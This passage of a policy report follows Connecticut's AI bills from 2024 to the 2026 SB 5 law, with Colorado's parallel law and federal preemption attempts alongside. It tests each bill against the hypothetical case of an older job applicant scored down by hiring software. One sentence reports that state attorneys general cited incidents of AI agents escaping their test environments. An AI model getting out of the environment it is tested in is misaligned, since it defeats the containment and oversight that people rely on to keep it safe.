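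By 2026, "AI prefers white men" was a poor summary of the evidence. This weakens Maroney's example more than the case for his bill, which would have protected everyone from discrimination based on a protected trait, including a white man whom the software marked down for his name. Because bias can reverse from one generation of models to the next, there is also a reason for the bill's recurring impact assessments.

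The audits tested models under controlled conditions, not the decisions of Connecticut employers. Human recruiters can be biased too. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes a well-known field experiment in which employers gave résumés with white-sounding names 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with African American names. Switching to software could reduce discrimination, but a company would need to test the software to know whether it did.

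### A rejected job applicant

The advocates largely agreed with Lamont about what existing law covered. Consumer Reports wrote that civil rights and consumer protection laws "no doubt apply" to AI. But the advocates objected that people cannot easily enforce those laws against a tool they do not know about.

Suppose a 58-year-old bookkeeper in New Haven applies for a job. The employer's software gives her résumé a low score because she graduated in 1989, and the employer rejects her.

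Under existing law, she can file an age discrimination complaint with the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities. But the email does not mention software, and she does not know how it scored younger applicants. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, wrote in its *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025) that Connecticut residents had "no way to know" whether companies were using AI in such decisions. An investigation might uncover the score if she complains, but she first needs a reason to suspect discrimination.

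SB 1249 would have changed nothing until a person complained of discrimination by an employer, who then could not have escaped responsibility by blaming the software. This protection would have started on October 1, 2025, a year before the main duties in SB 2 of 2025, and would have applied to lawsuits the person brought herself.

Under SB 2 of 2025, as drafted at the time of the hearing, she would have had much the same notice, explanation and chance to correct her data as the rejected rental applicant under the 2024 bill. The explanation also had to describe how much the software contributed to the decision. If it listed her graduation date as a reason, she would have had specific evidence to take to the commission.

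But the bill had gaps. She could have appealed to the employer only if the decision rested on inaccurate data, but her graduation year was accurate. She would not have received the employer's impact assessment, which might have shown whether the software rejected older applicants more often. As in 2024, the bill left enforcement to the attorney general, though it kept her existing rights to complain or sue.

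She might also never have received the notice. A "substantial factor" now had to alter the outcome of a decision, so the employer could say that its recruiter would have rejected her anyway. The definition also excluded some AI output if a person had meaningfully considered the data and could change the result. New York City's experience suggests that such definitions matter. Its law requires employers that use AI in hiring to publish bias audits and notify applicants, but it gave companies discretion to decide whether their software counted. EPIC cited a study in which fewer than 20 of 391 employers had posted the required audits or notices. Some of the others may not have used covered software, so they did not necessarily all break the law, but the figure shows how little a notice rule may reveal in practice.

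Lamont's side could also have replied that applicants rejected by human recruiters rarely learn the reason either, and that discrimination law has always had to work despite that. SB 2 of 2025 would have given the bookkeeper more information than someone turned down by a prejudiced manager. The best justification for the difference is that one vendor's product can apply the same flaw to applicants at hundreds of companies, which a single manager cannot do.

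Tanya Hughes, executive director of the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, strongly supported SB 2 of 2025 despite the governor's opposition. She testified that AI learns from data shaped by past discrimination and needs consistent oversight. Because her agency enforces existing discrimination law, it was well placed to judge whether that law was adequate, though her support does not prove that it was inadequate.

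### The advocates' statement and letter

Advocacy groups made two joint appeals that spring, with different targets. The first, which the ACLU of Connecticut published, was about Maroney's bill and did not mention Lamont's. Its nine signers included the state's NAACP conference, the Connecticut AFL-CIO, Consumer Reports and EPIC. They called SB 2 a "welcome step" and wanted to keep its notices, explanations and impact assessments. They also asked legislators to:

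- prohibit the sale or use of discriminatory AI systems
- make companies fix the discrimination that their assessments uncovered
- stop companies from avoiding the law by having a person rubber-stamp the software's decisions
- let workers and consumers sue

In a press release for the hearing, the ACLU of Connecticut (2025) said the groups could not support the bill without certain changes. Individually, EPIC testified in support, while the NAACP opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Maroney was therefore under pressure from both sides, and most of what these groups wanted would have made the bill harder for Lamont to accept.

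Consumer Reports also raised a problem that partly supports Lamont's preference for existing law. Older civil rights laws prohibit discrimination outright, while SB 2 of 2025 kept the 2024 bill's duty of reasonable care and its presumption in companies' favor. Consumer Reports feared that courts might apply this weaker standard in ordinary discrimination cases. The bill limited the presumption to cases brought by the attorney general, which was meant to prevent this.

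On March 21 the committee approved both bills. SB 1249 passed 20-1, and SB 2 of 2025 passed 17-4, according to CBIA's *Lawmakers Advance AI Regulatory Bills* (2025). The roll call in FastDemocracy's *An Act Addressing Innovations in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that Maroney and Lemar both voted for the governor's bill. The bills were compatible on discrimination, since Connecticut could bar companies from blaming their software for it and also require them to test the software.

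The second appeal came a week later and directly answered Lamont's bill. On March 28, the Consumer Federation of America (2025), EPIC, TechEquity and Access Humboldt wrote to legislative leaders of both parties, urging them to reject SB 1249 and to strengthen and pass SB 2. Only the Consumer Federation and EPIC had signed the earlier statement. The four groups argued that existing laws "cannot function effectively" when companies hide the tools from the people they affect. They also wrote that it "has never been in doubt" that AI is no defense to a discrimination claim. EPIC (2025) later added that restating the point could cause confusion.

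The groups overstated their case when they wrote that SB 1249 relieved AI developers of nearly all responsibility and shifted it to the Connecticut companies using their products. The bill did not repeal any developer's existing liability, and its ban on blaming AI applied to developers too. But it gave them no new duties, so the vendor whose software scored the bookkeeper would not have had to test it for age bias or tell the employer how it worked.

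## May 2025 to 2026: from a second defeat to an agreed law

Maroney brought SB 2 of 2025 to the Senate floor on May 14. To win Republican votes this time, he gave up the part of the bill he considered most important. He hoped that wider support would help the bill in the House, where the 2024 version had died.

### What Maroney gave up

On the morning of the vote, Maroney announced a version that replaced the bill's requirements to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including impact assessments, with incentives. According to Pluribus News, it would have shielded companies from punitive damages, the extra sums courts award to punish a defendant, if they voluntarily followed a nationally or internationally recognized framework for governing AI.

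Senate Democrats spent the day negotiating with Republicans. In the hours before the late-night vote, Maroney removed both sections on discrimination. The amended bill also exempted health care, as the hospitals had wanted.

Companies would still have had to tell people when AI was used in a consequential decision about them and what data it relied on. Craven (2025) reports in *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them* that people could also have appealed decisions based on materially incorrect information. The bill kept its less disputed sections on deepfake pornography and job training.

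The Senate passed the bill 32-4 shortly before midnight, with all 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans in favor. Paul Cicarella, the senior Republican senator on the General Law Committee, said the new version kept significant consumer protections while limiting companies' exposure to lawsuits.

Gary Winfield voted yes but protested. "This bill has a glaring hole in it," he said, according to CT Mirror, and he called the deleted provision important to the Black and Puerto Rican Caucus. Connecticut's older discrimination laws still applied, but the bill no longer required companies to check whether their software discriminated or rewarded them for doing so.

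Maroney told Pluribus News he was disappointed that he had not done the work to build the "bigger coalition" he had promised after the 2024 defeat. He said he would try again the next year.

Before the vote, Lamont had repeated his worry about "a patchwork quilt of regulations" and said Connecticut's would probably be "stricter and broader than most". He also told reporters that the state's consumer protection laws were already "really strong". But the next day he called Maroney's effort to win broader support "constructive" and said his office would look at the bill.

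### The House doesn't vote

Ritter said, "We'd love to run the bill" if its supporters reached a deal with the administration. Eighteen small business owners, three of them based outside Connecticut, then wrote to him demanding a vote, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Group of small business owners sends letter to CT House Speaker*. They argued that small firms could not afford lawyers to work through "a patchwork of confusing rules" and needed one clear framework. Lamont had also used the word "patchwork", but as a reason for Connecticut to hold back.

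The letter shows that some small firms wanted the law, although the owners said the state had more than 300,000 small businesses. Two of their claims were weak. They said the bill would protect customers from discrimination, but the Senate had just removed the sections meant to do that. They also said neighboring states had already settled on clear frameworks, but Maroney had said in February that those states were still considering bills.

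Ritter replied that Lamont still opposed the bill and that they were looking for a compromise. They did not find one. Lamont threatened a veto, and the session ended on June 4 without Ritter calling the bill for a vote.

Maroney had given up the discrimination rules without winning over the governor, which suggests that Lamont objected to more than those rules. A notice requirement that exists only in Connecticut also adds to the patchwork of state laws, even if it costs companies much less than an impact assessment.

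At a forum on June 24, Ritter said he had asked Maroney why Connecticut should go first. "Are we going to regulate the moon next?" he joked (Krechevsky, 2025, *At HBJ event, Lamont, Dem, GOP leaders express skepticism on AI regulation*). Ritter and Stephen Harding, the Senate's Republican leader, both doubted that a comprehensive bill could pass in the future.

Some of what Maroney wanted became law anyway. CT Mirror reported that the budget made it a crime to share synthetic sexual images of a person without consent and gave $500,000 to the state's online AI academy. A separate privacy law, Senate Bill 1295, gave consumers rights similar to those in the AI bill Lamont had blocked. They could opt out of having automated systems use their personal data for significant decisions on matters such as housing, insurance and employment. They could also question such decisions and, in housing cases,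 correct inaccurate data before the company reconsidered.

### The proposed federal ban

While SB 2 of 2025 was stalling, Republicans in Congress included a ten-year ban on passing or enforcing state AI laws in their budget bill. President Trump supported the ban. Lamont had long said he preferred federal rules, but the ban would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones, so waiting for Congress could have meant having no AI law until 2035.

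Duff made this argument on the day of the Senate vote, saying that congressional Republicans did not want to regulate AI and wanted to stop states from doing it. "Now, it's the wild west," he said. This was a better answer to Lamont than Duff's 2024 comparison with the early internet, because it rested on what Congress was proposing. But the proposed ban also gave cautious legislators a reason to hold off, since Congress might have canceled Connecticut's rules soon after companies had paid to comply with them.

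On June 26 Maroney called the proposed ban on state AI regulation "a significant overreach into states' rights". In Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Trump’s Push to Ban State Level AI Regulation* (2025), he said it would stop states from protecting children online, combating deepfake pornography, regulating self-driving cars and upholding their privacy laws. He did not mention hiring or lending, the subjects he and Lamont disagreed on most.

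The US Senate then voted 99-1 to remove the ban from the budget bill. Maroney welcomed the vote in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) and compared state AI laws to a "neighborhood watch for computer programs". He said "our laws" prevent AI from treating people unfairly when they seek jobs or loans. But the Connecticut laws that applied to private companies were mostly general discrimination laws. Lamont considered those laws sufficient, and Maroney disagreed.

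Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that threatened action against states with "onerous" AI rules. Duff replied in the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney, Looney & Duff Oppose Trump Executive Order* (2025) that "executive orders are not law." Maroney argued that people would not make full use of AI until they felt safe with it. Duff was right that a president cannot repeal a state law by order, but CT Mirror reported that some states scrapped proposals in response to the threat.

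In March 2026 the White House published a national framework that focused on protecting children and encouraged Congress to legislate. Some policy experts called it "empty" because it was vague and had no penalties. By June, states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning, according to the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

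Connecticut officials still wanted a federal law as well. In September the state's attorney general, William Tong, joined a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general who urged Congress to regulate the most advanced AI systems. They cited incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments (Connecticut Daily Intel, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). In November, Democrats in the US Senate were debating how to set rules quickly in the next Congress (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed neither a general AI law nor a ban on state AI laws.

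### The 2026 agreement

Maroney told CT Mirror in December 2025 that he wanted to look at "more the use than the technology". SB 2 had also regulated uses of AI, but it applied one set of duties to a long list of important decisions. In 2026 he wrote separate rules for a few specific uses, starting with chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.

Tong joined him at a news conference on February 5. Tong's presence mattered because he would enforce the new rules and already enforced many of the existing ones. His office published a memo on AI that month, which opponents cited as evidence that current law was enough. But after the bill passed, Tong said that "neither state nor federal law has kept pace".

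Lamont had two bills of his own that year. SB 86 proposed a regulatory sandbox, and House Bill 5037 restricted how social media companies treat minors. He also supported Maroney's chatbot rules. "I think that's my focus: protect the kids," he said in February.

On April 21, Maroney replaced the text of SB 5 with a version that included parts of both of Lamont's bills, along with rules on AI in employment from the Labor Committee. A veto would now have blocked Lamont's proposals as well as Maroney's. The merger also gave Ritter the deal between the two men that he had asked for in 2025.

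The bill, narrower at first, now had about 40 sections, and CT Mirror described it as close to SB 2 of 2025 in scale and breadth. Rob Sampson, a Republican senator, complained that it was the third or fourth complete rewrite in about 24 hours. Harding repeated the argument for leaving AI to the federal government. Looney replied that history "will not look with favor on those who say that we should wait".

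The Senate passed SB 5 that night by 32-4, the same margin as in 2025, and the same four Republicans voted against it. On May 1 the House passed it 131-17, and all 17 opponents were Republicans. Many other House Republicans had come to support the bill. David Rutigliano, who led the questioning for his party, told colleagues that "we're not stifling innovation", and others said the bill had addressed their concerns about small businesses, CT Mirror reported. Bill Buckbee, also a Republican, said the rules for children felt "more like theater" because a state could do little to regulate the internet.

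Lamont signed the bill on May 27, 2026, according to the official history in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, give the date as May 29. The public ceremony was on June 2.

Lamont said in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026), "We can no longer wait for Washington, D.C. to do the right thing." Maroney had said nearly the same thing when the Senate passed the bill. Lamont added that the bill struck "a good balance" between protecting children, treating workers fairly and promoting innovation, and he thanked Maroney for his advocacy.

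Lamont had clearly changed his mind about waiting for Congress, at least on some subjects. But his remark about Washington concerned social media and parents' control over it. The main dispute in 2025 had been whether existing discrimination law was adequate, and he did not say that it was inadequate.

### Which discrimination protections survived

| | SB 2 of 2024, as the Senate passed it | SB 2 of 2025 | SB 5 of 2026, as enacted |
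|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Jobs, loans, housing, health care and others | Similar range, but the Senate exempted health care | Jobs only |
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Removed on May 14 | No |
| Impact assessments | Yes | Removed on May 14 | No |
| Notice that AI is involved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal | Yes, with human review if feasible | Only if the data was wrong | No |

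SB 5 has two main protections for workers and job applicants. Under the text published by the Connecticut General Assembly, the first requires employers to tell them in writing, before making a decision about them, that they are using AI, which product it is, what kinds of personal data it will analyze and where the data came from. This applies to software that employers deploy from October 1, 2027. As in the earlier bills, only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules.

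The second, in force since October 1, 2026, is that an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination complaint by pointing to its use of AI. This rule closely resembles a section of Lamont's SB 1249, although SB 5 limits it to employment and leaves out the exception for clearly labeled chatbots. The main discrimination provision in the final law is therefore closer to Lamont's 2025 bill than to Maroney's.

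A weaker form of Maroney's approach remains. When the state's human rights commission or a court considers a complaint, it may look at whether the employer tested its software for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test without requiring it, much like the incentive Maroney offered on the morning of May 14, 2025.

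If the 58-year-old bookkeeper applied for another job in 2028, SB 5 would require that she be told before the decision that software was scoring her and which product it was. As under SB 2 of 2025, she might not get this notice, because the employer first judges whether the software "meaningfully alters the outcome". If she complained of age discrimination, the employer could not blame the software. But SB 5 would give her no right to an explanation of her rejection or to an appeal. These rules would not help the woman who applied for an apartment in Hartford, though the 2025 privacy law might.

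Most of the rest of SB 5 has little to do with discrimination. Companion chatbots must respond to signs of suicide risk, and social media companies need a parent's permission before showing minors an addictive personalized feed. Companies that train the largest AI models may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. The law orders only a plan for a regulatory sandbox, with recommendations due by January 1, 2028, though Lamont's office said the law "establishes" one.

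### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado, which had acted first, dropped its own duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination in the same month that Lamont signed SB 5. Its legislature had failed to amend the 2024 law in 2025, and the start date was postponed to June 30, 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. Governor Polis signed a replacement law on May 14, exactly a year after Connecticut's Senate removed the discrimination sections from its bill.

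Colorado's new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time.

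Colorado's experience supports Lamont's caution about timing, since Connecticut would probably have faced similar delays and rewriting. It provides much less evidence about his prediction that startups would leave. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes that many people in the technology industry expected companies to avoid Colorado. The 2024 law never took effect, so that expectation was never tested. Even after the revision, Colorado's law covers more kinds of decisions than SB 5, including decisions about education.

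### Plans for 2027

On July 8, within six weeks of the signing ceremony, Looney, Duff and Maroney praised a new Illinois law that makes AI developers assess whether their products could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. In Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Sens. Looney, Duff, and Maroney Praise Illinois Passage of Tough A.I. Law* (2026), they called SB 5 "solid" but said "we can do more". They encouraged the 2027 legislature to follow New York, California and Illinois with stricter safety requirements for developers.

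They did not ask to restore the duty of care or the impact assessments against discrimination. They also now had different companies in mind. A rule for developers of the most powerful models would not cover the Hartford landlord, and it would cover few, if any, of the startups Lamont worried about. Following other states' laws would also answer part of his objection to a patchwork of state rules.

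On September 21, Duff (2026) went further in *No new data centers in New England until we write the rules*, calling for a halt to new data centers anywhere on the New England power grid until there are strict laws on AI and data centers.

Lamont won a third term on November 3, defeating Ryan Fazio, one of the four senators who had voted against both SB 2 of 2025 and SB 5. He received about 59% of the vote in unofficial returns (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Lamont wins third term as Connecticut governor, defeating Republican Ryan Fazio*). Democrats kept all 25 of their state Senate seats, including Maroney's Milford district, and won at least seven more. Harding lost his seat (CT Capitol Dispatch, 2026, *Senate Democrats Win Largest CT Senate Majority Ever*). Two days after the election, Democrats endorsed Ritter to lead the House again and Duff to take Looney's position as Senate leader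 (Pazniokas, 2026, *Democrats endorse Matt Ritter, Bob Duff to lead General Assembly*).

The larger Senate majority may not matter much for AI legislation. The Senate passed Maroney's bills every time even without it, and Lamont and Ritter, who together stopped two of those bills, are both set to stay in office.
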